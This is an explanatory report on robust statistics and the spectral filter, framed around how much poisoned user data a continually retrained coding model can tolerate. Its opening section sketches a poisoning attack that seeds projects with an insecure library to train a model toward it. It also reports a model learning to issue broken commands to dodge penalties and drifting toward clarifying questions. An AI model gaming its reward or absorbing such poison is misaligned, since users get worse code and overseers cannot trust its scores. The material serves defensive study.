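# Robust high-dimensional statistics and the share of bad data a self-updating model can tolerate

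## What does it mean to learn from contaminated data?

Robust statistics studies what can be learned from data when some of them are wrong. The errors may be innocent, such as a clerk's mistake or a formula that only roughly fits the population, or an adversary may have planted them. The central quantity is the contamination rate, ε, which is the fraction of the data that an adversary controls. The points the adversary chose are called the poison, and the rest are called the honest data. The subject now matters directly for machine learning because a company can keep training a deployed model on what its customers type and click, and almost anyone can become a customer. A model whose weights change repeatedly in this way is called a self-updating model.

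### A model that trains on its users

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained Composer on live use. The site Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes outputs more likely if they earned a high score, called the reward, and less likely if they earned a low one.

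Each training round begins with billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards, and the training code uses these to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights. Engineers then run test suites on the new version to check for serious regressions, and deploy it if the results are good. A round takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day. The speed matters because rewards earned by an old version are a poor guide for a new one, and the signal is so noisy that it takes large batches to see any progress.

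Jackson and colleagues give no formula for the reward, but they explain that part of it comes from the edits the model makes and that users' feedback on an edit arrives within an hour. When they compared versions on live traffic, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They do not state whether the reward counts these two measures.

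A hostile user could control much of this data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets of anyone who turns off Privacy Mode. An adversary therefore needs an account and one change of settings, and can multiply the effect with fake accounts. They would choose the request, the code Composer works in, whether to keep or delete the edit, and whether to complain. They would not choose Composer's answer, but their request can strongly influence it. For example, someone could fill a project with calls to an insecure library, ask for a login page, and keep every edit that uses the library.

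The test suites protect only partly against poisoned data. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Poison that changes the model's behaviour only in situations unlike those tasks would not change its CursorBench score.

The loop has already taught Composer bad behaviour without any adversary. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor never penalised discarded examples. Later it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which Cursor's staff caught through monitoring and corrected by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such faults easier to find, because people with work to do complain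 about them. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the people complaining are honest. A careful adversary would also aim for a shift much smaller than a sharp fall in the rate of edits.

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with synthetic tasks and written hints but does not mention the five-hour loop, which may no longer run in this form. Cursor still trains on user data in other ways. It says its later model, Grok 4.5, was trained partly on trillions of tokens from real sessions between developers and agents.

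### Why a training step estimates a mean

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, θ. The length of the list is the number of dimensions, d, and for the base model on which Cursor built Composer 2 it is 1.04 trillion. Suppose the trainer wants to raise some quantity, such as the average reward. The gradient of that quantity is another list of d numbers, one for each weight, and each number gives the rate at which the quantity rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way along the gradient:

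θ_new = θ + α·g

where g is the gradient and α is a small step size.

The difficulty is that nobody can compute g exactly, since it depends on everything users might do. Cursor's earlier loop for Tab, a model that proposes the programmer's next edit, shows how one gets round this. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it pays to show it exactly when p is above 25%. A result called the policy gradient theorem then gives the gradient of the average reward as

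g = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, R is the reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over all possible interactions. Each recorded interaction gives one vector, R · ∇ log π(a | s), and the trainer uses the plain average of these vectors in place of g.

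A training step is a case of an old problem in statistics, estimating the mean of an unknown distribution from a sample. The distribution has as many dimensions as the model has weights. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists gradient descent among the procedures that rest on mean estimation. Ordinary training on text has the same structure, because the gradient of the average error is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. For Composer 2's main training, on simulated tasks, however, Cursor used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each coordinate using past gradients before it moves the weights. Adam still takes the average gradient as input, so an error in it still reaches the weights, but not in simple proportion.

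Later sections also use the covariance, the d-by-d matrix Σ = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ], which describes how widely the points scatter around their mean μ. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of the data along v. Honest data have bounded covariance if this variance is at most σ² in every direction, for some fixed σ.

Random scatter among honest points averages out as the sample grows, but the error from poisoned points does not. *Robust Statistics* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through the simplest attack, in which a fraction ε of the points all sit at the same displacement v from the true mean. This moves the average by ε times the length of v. With 1% poison at a distance of 50, the average is off by 0.5, whether the batch holds a thousand interactions or a billion.

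### Three adversaries

The threat from contaminated data depends not only on the contamination rate but also on what the adversary can see and whether they can remove honest points or only add their own. Three models of the adversary are in common use, and Tab's simplified reward, which is 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, is enough to compare them. If honest users accept a suggestion 30% of the time, a batch of ten showings might contain three acceptances and seven rejections, for an average reward of (3 × 0.75 − 7 × 0.25)/10 = +0.05. All ten points concern the same suggestion in the same situation, so their gradients are the same vector scaled by different rewards, and the sign of the average reward determines whether training makes the suggestion more or less common. Suppose an adversary with ε = 20% wants training to suppress this suggestion.

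The weakest of the three works under Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. The data come from a mixture,

P = (1 − ε)·X + ε·N

where X is the honest distribution and N is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary picks N without seeing the honest points and can only add to them. In the example, each of the ten points is an honest response with probability 80% and a planted rejection with probability 20%. The expected rate of acceptance falls to 0.8 × 30% = 24%, and the average reward to −0.01. Training now discourages a suggestion that honest users like often enough to be worth showing.

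Under oblivious corruption, the adversary looks at each honest point without knowing the others and may replace it, as long as it replaces at most a fraction ε on average. It can therefore remove honest points as well as add bad ones. The adversary in the example leaves the rejections alone and turns each acceptance into a rejection with probability two thirds, which uses exactly the whole budget (30% × 2/3 = 20%). Acceptances fall to 10% and the average reward to −0.15. The number of points changed in a batch still varies by chance. In a batch with three acceptances, this adversary changes fewer than two of them about a quarter of the time.

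Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the entire sample, knows which algorithm the trainer will run, and then replaces any εn of the n points with anything at all. In the example, the adversary replaces two of the three acceptances every time, so the average reward is −0.15 and no longer depends on chance. The gain over oblivious corruption is small here because the trainer only takes an average. It is larger against a trainer who tries to clean the data. If the trainer throws out the points farthest from the rest, an adversary who has the whole sample can work out where the cutoff will fall and place the poisoned points just inside it.

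Authors use these names differently, which can mislead. Hopkins and colleagues give "Huber contamination" as another name for strong contamination in their formal definition, but a few pages later rank the additive mixture as a separate, weaker model. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use Huber's name only for the mixture, as Kamath does, and this report does the same from here on. "Oblivious" also has two meanings. For Diakonikolas and Kane, an oblivious adversary can't see the honest points, whereas for Hopkins and colleagues it sees each point, but only one at a time. The two accounts agree on the middle model. Diakonikolas and Kane define it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and let the adversary replace X with any distribution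 within distance ε of it. Replacing single points at an average rate of ε produces such a distribution.

The contamination model determines which adversaries a theorem covers. A guarantee against Huber contamination does not cover an adversary who can delete honest points, while a guarantee against strong contamination carries over to the weaker models almost unchanged. Hopkins and colleagues sketch the reason. An adversary who alters each of n points with probability ε will, except with a tiny probability, alter fewer than 2εn of them, so an algorithm that withstands strong contamination at rate 2ε will withstand this adversary too. In the other direction, they note that for many tasks the strong and oblivious models become equivalent if one allows a larger sample and trains on a random part of it. Kamath lists the exact difference in power between the adversaries as a question still under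 research.

Hostile users of a product like Cursor fall somewhere between these models. Someone who controls only their own accounts can add interactions but not delete anyone else's, which is close to Huber contamination. But programmers install each other's code, so an adversary who plants something in a popular library changes what happens in honest developers' sessions, which amounts to replacing honest points. It therefore seems prudent to plan for strong contamination.

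### The breakdown point

One traditional measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest contamination rate at which an adversary can make its error arbitrarily large. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 11 have a mean of 6 and a median (the middle value in order of size) of 6. If an adversary replaces the 11 with 1,100, the median stays at 6 but the mean rises to 105, and a larger replacement would raise it further, without limit. A single bad point can do this to the mean of a sample of any size, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n for a sample of n points, which goes to zero as the sample grows.

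The median after the same change is still 6. If the numbers from 1 to 5 are all replaced with a million, the median rises to 11, which is badly off but still one of the original numbers. The median becomes a million only after a sixth replacement, so its breakdown point is 6/11 here and approaches one half in large samples. No estimator of the mean can do better than one half in general, because an adversary who controls half of the data can make a false distribution look exactly as credible as the true one.

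A high breakdown point guarantees only that an estimate stays bounded under heavy contamination. Five bad points in eleven left the median finite but moved it from 6 to 11, and in the training example, 20% contamination reversed the direction of learning with no extreme value in the batch. For a model in training, the size of the error below the breakdown point matters more than the breakdown point itself.

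The theory of such errors goes back to John Tukey's 1960 work on samples from contaminated distributions and the 1964 paper in which Huber proposed the mixture model. Early methods such as the median work well in one dimension, but for decades no known method was both accurate and practical to compute in many dimensions. Tukey's 1975 generalisation of the median is accurate in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard, and the known exact methods become impractical as the dimension grows. The estimators that a computer could handle had errors that grew with the dimension. In 1997 Huber observed, in a passage Kamath quotes, that the recent proposals seemed unusable even for a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Two groups made progress on this problem at the same time in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart gave the first algorithm that runs in reasonable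 (polynomial) time and whose error from contamination does not depend on the dimension, and Lai, Rao and Vempala gave one whose error grows only with the square root of the dimension's logarithm.

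## How much error must any method accept at a given contamination rate?

No algorithm can completely undo contamination, even with unlimited data and computing time, because two different honest populations can lead to the same contaminated data. For example, Cursor's simplified reward for Tab makes a suggestion worth showing when users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose a trainer sees exactly 25% acceptance over a billion showings and knows that an adversary may have replaced up to 5% of the data points. The honest rate could be 30%, with the adversary turning acceptances into rejections, or 20%, with the adversary doing the opposite. The trainer should encourage the suggestion in the first case and discourage it in the second, but can't tell from the data which case is true.

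The lower bounds below all use this argument. Suppose an adversary can corrupt samples from either of two honest distributions, X and X′, so that they follow the same distribution Y. An estimator that receives samples from Y must give the same answer in both cases. If the means of X and X′ are a distance Δ apart, that answer is wrong by at least Δ/2 in one of them. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how far apart two such means can be, which depends on ε and on which distributions the trainer counts as honest.

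### The limit at one half

At ε = 1/2 the two means can be any distance apart. Let D₁ and D₂ be two distributions that the trainer would accept as honest. The data follow the mixture ½D₁ + ½D₂ whether the honest data come from D₁ and the poison from D₂ or the other way round, so the trainer cannot tell which distribution is honest. The adversary needs only Huber contamination for this, and it works even if the trainer knows the honest data are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a particular spread, because D₁ and D₂ can be Gaussians with that spread and different centres. At or above one half, a trainer can at best get a short list of candidate answers that includes a good one.

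When less than half the data is contaminated, the error is finite, and for Gaussian data it grows slowly with the contamination rate ε. In one dimension, an adversary does the most damage to the median by moving the lowest points far to the right. The median then lands at the 1/2 + ε quantile of the honest distribution. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that is 0.25σ from the true mean at 10% contamination, 1.3σ at 40%, 2.3σ at 49% and 3.7σ at 49.99%. No other estimator has a smaller worst-case error, because an adversary can turn either of two Gaussians at total variation distance 2ε into the same distribution, halfway between them. A lemma in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), which goes back to Kotekal and Gao, implies that as ε approaches one half, the means of two such Gaussians can differ by order σ√log(1/(1 − 2ε)), which goes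 to infinity very slowly.

### Why some assumption about the honest data is necessary

If the trainer assumes nothing about the honest data, no method can bound its error in estimating the mean, even at 1% contamination. Suppose 99% of the observations lie near 0 and 1% lie at one million. An adversary may have planted the outliers, in which case the true mean is near 0, or all the data may be honest, in which case it is about 10,000. Moving the outliers farther out makes the gap between these means arbitrarily large. The example in Hopkins and colleagues, which compares a Gaussian far to the left plus 1% poison on the right with its mirror image, doesn't show this, because the location of 99% of the points would reveal which side is honest.

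Contamination can also destroy information that would otherwise be easy to get. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which the mean itself appears with probability ε and no other value ever repeats. Without an adversary, the trainer can find the mean by waiting until a value appears twice. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can replace every copy of that value with any other value, and the trainer can then no longer recover the mean.

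The trainer must therefore rule out some distributions, and the more they can rule out, the smaller the error. In the extreme case, where all honest points are identical, the majority value is exactly right at any contamination rate below one half. The two standard assumptions, that the honest data are Gaussian or that they have bounded covariance, are more realistic.

### Gaussian data: an error of order ε

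Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ in every direction overlap heavily when their means are close. If the means are a small distance δσ apart, the total variation distance is about δ/√(2π), or 0.4δ, according to a lemma in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017).

An adversary who can only add points can make two such distributions, with densities p₁ and p₂, indistinguishable. If the honest data come from p₁, the adversary adds points wherever p₂ is larger, in proportion to p₂ − p₁, and does the reverse if they come from p₂. Either way, the density of the contaminated data is proportional to the larger of p₁ and p₂ at each place. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is t, the added points make up a fraction t/(1 + t) of the data, which is just under t.

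An adversary who contaminates a fraction ε of the data can make two Gaussians with standard deviation σ indistinguishable when their means are about √(2π)·ε·σ, or 2.5εσ, apart. Every estimator then has an error of at least half that distance, 1.25εσ, for one of the two. At ε = 1%, the minimum error is 0.0125σ. An adversary who can replace honest points can make distributions at total variation distance 2ε indistinguishable, which doubles the minimum error.

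This minimum error exists because the adversary can invent points, and more data does not lower it. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies a milder adversary who can only remove genuine points. Each point goes missing with a probability that may depend on its value but is at most ε, and the trainer can see how many are missing. In this setting the error goes to zero as the sample grows, but the number of points needed rises exponentially in the inverse square of the target error.

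The order-ε floor is attainable in any number of dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator that takes the median of the data along on the order of 2^d directions, then finds a point consistent with all the medians. Its error is of order εσ and does not depend on d. However, the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the estimator is too slow to use when d is large.

### Bounded covariance: an error of order √ε

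A Gaussian assumption is strong enough that a trainer can safely discard any point more than 10σ above the mean, because an honest point lands that far out only about once in 10²³ draws. Discarding such points is not safe if the trainer assumes only that the variance is at most σ², because honest points that far out could then be much more common.

Suppose σ = 1 and ε = 1%. Distribution X has all its mass at 0, while X′ has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 10. The mean of X′ is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01 × 10² − 0.1² = 0.99, so both distributions satisfy the assumption. If the honest data come from X and an adversary places 1% of the points at 10, the data look exactly like honest data from X′. The means differ by 0.1, so every estimator is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, which is four times the minimum error for Gaussian data. In general, the outlying mass is at 1/√ε and shifts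 the mean by ε × 1/√ε = √ε.

The adversary gains nothing by placing the bad points further out. With 1% of the mass at 20 instead of 10, the variance of X′ would be 3.96, and the trainer could conclude that at least some of those points were fake. The poison shifts the mean by its share of the data times its distance, and the adversary can hide it only at distances where honest points might plausibly lie. If the trainer also knows that the average fourth power of the honest data is at most 1, that distance is at most ε^(−1/4), and the shift is ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at 1%. If the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are at least as light as a Gaussian's, the distance is of order √log(1/ε) and the shift is of order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and Kane note that no algorithm can do better than this for sub-Gaussian data in general. Gaussian data allow an error of order ε because the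 trainer knows the shape of the whole distribution, not just its tails. In particular, a Gaussian is symmetric, so its median equals its mean.

Under bounded covariance, an adversary can force an error of at most order √ε. The proof uses a lemma that Hopkins and colleagues call the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation. If two real-valued random variables each have variance at most σ² and are within total variation distance ε of each other, their means differ by at most order √ε·σ.

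The proof draws Z and Y together in pairs, in such a way that each has its own distribution but the two values agree as often as possible. Such a joint draw is called a coupling, and in the best one Z and Y differ with probability exactly equal to their total variation distance, so at most ε. Write Δ for E[Z] − E[Y]. Pairs that agree contribute nothing to Δ, so

Δ = E[(Z − Y) · 1{Z ≠ Y}]

where 1{Z ≠ Y} is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they agree. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this average by the product of two simpler averages:

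Δ² ≤ E[(Z − Y)²] · Pr[Z ≠ Y] ≤ ε · E[(Z − Y)²]

The average squared difference equals the variance of Z − Y plus Δ². The variance of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two variances, which is 4σ² here. Therefore Δ² ≤ ε(4σ² + Δ²), and solving for Δ gives

|Δ| ≤ 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε))

At ε = 1% the bound is 0.201σ, and a pair of distributions attains it. With σ = 1, one distribution has 1% of its mass at 10.05 and the rest at 0, and the other has 1% at −10.05 and the rest at 0. Their means are 0.201 apart.

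The lemma leads to an estimator. Hopkins and colleagues propose searching for a set of n points that agrees with the contaminated data on all but εn points and has variance at most σ² in every direction. The honest sample meets both conditions, apart from sampling noise, so such a set exists. The set the search finds differs from the honest sample in at most 2εn points, because the adversary changed at most εn and the search changed at most εn more. Applying the lemma at rate 2ε along the line joining the two sets' means bounds the error by 2σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is 0.29σ at 1% contamination. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the variance is bounded along every line.

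Searching through all such sets takes time exponential in n. Under bounded covariance, the spectral filter, explained in the next section, runs in polynomial time, and its error is larger by at most a constant factor.

### The price of fast computation for Gaussian data

For Gaussian data, how much accuracy is lost by using a fast algorithm depends on whether the adversary can remove honest points. If the adversary can only add points, the loss is small. When the covariance is known, the 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues runs in polynomial time with an error of about 1.77εσ, which is √2 times the minimum possible. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduced the running time to almost linear in the size of the data while keeping the error at order ε. Under strong contamination, where the adversary can also remove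 honest points, the known polynomial-time algorithms only achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε).

The difference arises because fast methods detect poison by looking for directions in which the data vary more than they should. Suppose an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the data wants to drag the mean to the left. If they can only add points, those within about one standard deviation of the mean don't raise the variance, but they shift the mean only by order ε. Points further out shift it more but raise the variance. An adversary who can replace points can instead move the highest 1% of the honest points, which lie on average 2.7σ above the mean, to 2.7σ below it. This shifts the mean by 0.053σ but hardly changes the variance, because removing points from one tail lowers the variance about as much as adding them to the other raises it.

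A median along the right direction would resist much of this shift, but the trainer does not know which direction that is, and in high dimensions there are far too many to try. In the additive case, the 2017 algorithm avoids this problem by checking several perpendicular directions at once. An honest point may lie far out in one direction but rarely in many, so the algorithm can remove poisoned points that would pass a test in any single direction. Excess variance can then remain only in a number of directions small enough for a slow method to handle.

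Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give the main evidence that the gap under strong contamination is real. They construct data that are exactly Gaussian in every direction but one. In that hidden direction, the data follow a Gaussian with a shifted mean, contaminated so that its first several moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of an unshifted Gaussian. An algorithm that compares low moments cannot detect the shift, and a direction chosen at random will almost certainly look Gaussian.

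Their theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which never look at individual points. Instead, they ask for the average of a bounded function over the distribution and receive an answer that may be off by a tolerance τ. Averaging about 1/τ² samples gives the same precision. To improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε) by at least a small power of log(1/ε), such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance so small that the equivalent sample size is larger than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. The theorem does not apply to Huber contamination. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches error of order ε when the adversary can both add and remove points, but its running time grows like d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε).

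The lecture notes by Hopkins and colleagues conflict with these results. They state that an efficient algorithm achieves order-ε error for Gaussians under strong contamination, without requiring a known covariance. The research papers do not support this. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), the smallest possible error is of order ε in both models, but there is evidence that every polynomial-time algorithm under strong contamination has error of at least order ε√log(1/ε). The confusion may come from the 2017 paper, which uses "strong contamination" for an adversary who sees the honest points but can only add to them. One could defend the notes by treating ε as a fixed constant, which makes a running time of d to the power √log(1/ε) technically polynomial, but that power grows as ε shrinks, and the algorithm with that running time assumes a known covariance.

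The evidence for the gap is strong but not a proof, because statistical queries cover most standard techniques but not every possible algorithm. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding the hidden direction is also hard for sum-of-squares methods, a family of optimisation techniques that includes many of the strongest known algorithms. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness result to every test that compares a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold. It also shows that for some hidden distributions such a test needs only about the square root of the number of samples that earlier bounds had suggested, though the number needed still grows quickly as the adversary matches more moments.

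Lower bounds of this kind have misled researchers before. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe a problem of recovering a signal of length p from a noisy four-dimensional array. The statistical-query bound is at least p³ samples, but an efficient spectral method needs only about p². A lattice-based technique also solves some versions of the hidden-direction problem quickly, but only when the hidden distribution is discrete, and a little noise makes it fail. Researchers could settle the matter for practical purposes by proving that a faster robust algorithm would also break a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The 2024 paper reports that such proofs exist only when the hidden distribution is essentially a mixture of Gaussians.

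Even if the gap is real, it is small at realistic contamination rates. The factor √log(1/ε) is 2.6 at a rate of 0.1% and 1.5 at 10%. Weakening the assumption from Gaussian data to bounded covariance multiplies the error by 1/√ε, which is 32 at 0.1% and 3.2 at 10%. What the trainer can safely assume about the honest data therefore matters much more than how long the algorithm may run. The table gives the achievable errors in units of σ and omits constant factors, so the true figures may be several times larger. The theorems for fast algorithms on Gaussian data hold only below some small, unspecified contamination rate, so the last rows may lie outside their range.

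| Contamination rate ε | Gaussian data, any algorithm; also fast algorithms if the adversary only adds points (ε) | Gaussian data, fast algorithms under strong contamination (ε√log(1/ε)) | Bounded covariance, any algorithm, including fast ones (√ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

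## How does the spectral filter catch what norm checks and medians miss?

Suppose the honest data are standard Gaussian in d = 10,000 dimensions, so each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trainer wants to estimate the honest data's mean from n = 100 million points, 1% of which an adversary chose. If every point were honest, the average would miss the true mean by about √(d/n) = 0.01. With 1% poison, no method can guarantee an error below about 0.0125. The simplest robust methods can be off by about 1.

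### Distance checks

The obvious defence, throwing out any point that lies too far from the rest, works badly in many dimensions because the honest points are themselves far from the centre. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the distance is about √10,000 = 100. Nearly every honest point is between 97 and 103 from the centre. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, picture such data as a thin spherical shell.

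The adversary can also place the poison inside the shell, for example by setting all 10,000 coordinates of every poisoned point to 1. Each poisoned point is then exactly 100 from the centre, and a trainer who discarded everything at least that far away would lose half of the honest data. No single coordinate looks odd either, since about a third of honest values are at least 1 away from zero. But the poison moves the average by 0.01 in every coordinate, and by Pythagoras' theorem the total shift is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is 100 times the sampling error.

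The same attack works in any number of dimensions d. Honest points lie about √d from the centre, so bad points making up a fraction ε of the data can all lie at that distance in one direction and still pass the norm check. They move the average by about ε√d. In a million dimensions, 1% bad data would shift it by 10.

### Medians

Taking the median of each coordinate separately does worse than the plain average against the poison above, even though the median resists outliers in one dimension. In each coordinate, 1% of the values are poison, and all of them lie above the middle. The median therefore moves up to 0.0127, the value that 50.5% of the honest data fall below. Over 10,000 coordinates, these shifts combine to 1.27, whereas the average moved by 1.

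The median's resistance to distant points doesn't help here, because the poison is only one unit out in every coordinate. For small ε, the worst error in each coordinate is about 1.25ε, and d such errors combine to about 1.25ε√d. As Diakonikolas and colleagues point out, the damage comes from a direction that doesn't line up with the axes. Poison placed 100 units out along a single axis would move only that coordinate's median, for a total error of 0.0127.

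The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, treats all directions alike. In effect, each data point pulls on the estimate with the same strength, however far away it is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel. Suppose the estimate has moved a distance t towards the poison. The poison, 1% of the data, pulls it further with full strength. The honest points are about 100 away in directions almost perpendicular to the shift, so only a fraction t/100 of their pull brings the estimate back. The pulls balance when 0.99 × t/100 = 0.01, which gives t = 1.01. Lai, Rao and Vempala prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that this error grows in proportion to ε√d, even when the trainer has unlimited data.

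Tukey's median does avoid the problem. Each candidate point is scored by the flat cut through it that leaves the fewest data points on one side, and the Tukey median is the candidate for which this smallest count is largest. In the example, every cut through the true mean leaves at least 49.5% of the data on each side. For a candidate r standard deviations from the true mean, some cut leaves on one side only the honest points more than r standard deviations out in that direction, plus at most the 1% of poison. Once r exceeds 0.025, that total is less than 49.5%, so the Tukey median must lie within 0.025 standard deviations of the true mean, apart from sampling error.

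That is 50 times better than the coordinate-wise median, but it is impractical to compute because it requires checking cuts in every direction. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no moderately large dataset with more than six dimensions for which anyone had computed it. The known shortcuts lose accuracy as the dimension grows.

### The direction of largest variance

Nobody can identify all the poison in this example. If the adversary scattered the million poisoned points at distance 100 in random directions, they would look exactly like honest points. They would also do almost no harm, because their displacements would largely cancel and move the average by only about 0.001. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a robust method only needs to handle poison that pushes the average in a consistent direction.

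Poison of that kind raises the variance in one direction. Let u be the direction of the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Along u, a poisoned point is 100 units from the centre, while the honest points follow a standard Gaussian, and probably none of the 99 million is more than 6 units out. The variance along u is therefore about 100, of which the honest points account for about 1. Along any single coordinate the variance is still 1.00, so checking the coordinates one by one does not reveal the poison.

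The trainer doesn't know u in advance but can calculate it. An eigenvector of a covariance matrix Σ is a vector that Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The direction of largest variance is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Finding it takes polynomial time, so a computer can efficiently search all directions for the largest variance, although it cannot do the same for the Tukey median.

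Large variance reveals the attack, and small variance guarantees that the average is accurate. Take any direction v, and let m be the distance along v between the average of the poison and the average of the honest points. The variance of the whole dataset along v is

(1 − ε)·V_honest + ε·V_poison + ε(1 − ε)·m²

where V_honest and V_poison are the variances within the two groups. Suppose the trainer finds that no direction has variance above 2. V_honest is 1 in the example and V_poison cannot be negative, so 0.99 + 0.0099m² ≤ 2, and m is at most 10.1. The poison moves the average by εm, which is at most 0.101. This holds in every direction, including the one in which the average actually moved, so 0.101 limits the whole error that the added poison causes. The number of dimensions does not appear in the calculation.

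In general, if the largest variance in any direction is λ, poison that the adversary adds to standard Gaussian data shifts the average by at most

√( ε(λ − 1 + ε) / (1 − ε) )

The adversary cannot get around this limit by spreading the poison over many directions. Suppose they split it into 100 equal groups and place each one 100 units out along its own perpendicular direction. Each group is 0.01% of the data and adds 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the variance along its direction, so the largest variance stays just under 2. Each group also shifts the average by 0.01, and 100 perpendicular shifts of 0.01 combine to 0.1. The variance check has reduced the possible damage from 1 to 0.1.

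### The algorithm

The spectral filter alternates between checking the largest variance and removing points. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The steps are:

1. Discard any point that is so far from the others that no honest point could plausibly lie there.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction v of largest variance and the variance λ along it.
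4. If λ is below a chosen threshold, output μ and stop.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from μ along v, remove the most extreme points, and return to step 2.

In the example, the first pass finds v = u and λ = 100. Along u, the contaminated mean is 1 unit from the true mean, so the honest points lie within about 7 units of the contaminated mean and the poison lies 99 units away. Removing everything more than 10 units out deletes all of the poison and none of the honest data. On the second pass the largest variance is about 1.02, which exceeds 1 only because of sampling noise, so the algorithm stops. The remaining error is the sampling error of 0.01.

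The filter does not need to remove all the poison. If the adversary places the poisoned points so that the largest variance in any direction stays below the threshold, the filter stops at once and removes none of them, but they cannot move the average far.

How far the poison can shift the average depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on what the trainer can assume about the honest data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2017) sets the threshold at 9 for honest data known only to have variance at most 1 in every direction. The honest variance along the direction of the shift could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and at 1% contamination the added poison can shift the average by up to 0.30. If the trainer knows that the honest data are Gaussian with variance exactly 1, the threshold can be much closer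 to 1. The paper's published code uses 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), according to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). At 1% contamination this threshold is 1.14, and the possible shift falls to 0.04.

### Stability

The guarantee requires that no small group of honest points has much influence on the mean or the variance in any direction. Otherwise, the adversary could do damage by deleting that group, or the filter could do it by mistake. Diakonikolas and Kane call this property stability. A set of honest points with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if the following two conditions hold for every direction v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points:

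- The subset's average along v is within δ of the true mean.
- The subset's average squared distance from μ along v is within δ²/ε of 1.

For Gaussian data at ε = 1%, removing the highest 1% of points along any direction lowers the average by 0.027. Removing the 1% farthest from the mean on either side lowers the average squared distance from the mean from 1 to 0.925. Both conditions therefore hold with δ = 0.028 if the sample is large enough.

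The second condition sets a lower and an upper limit on the honest variance. The lower limit restricts how much poison an adversary can hide by deleting honest points from the tails, so a small variance still guarantees an accurate average. With 1% poison and a variance threshold of 2, deleting 1% of the honest points raises the largest possible error from 0.10 to about 0.13. The upper limit ensures that honest points can't cause a large variance on their own, so poison must be responsible for any large variance the filter finds.

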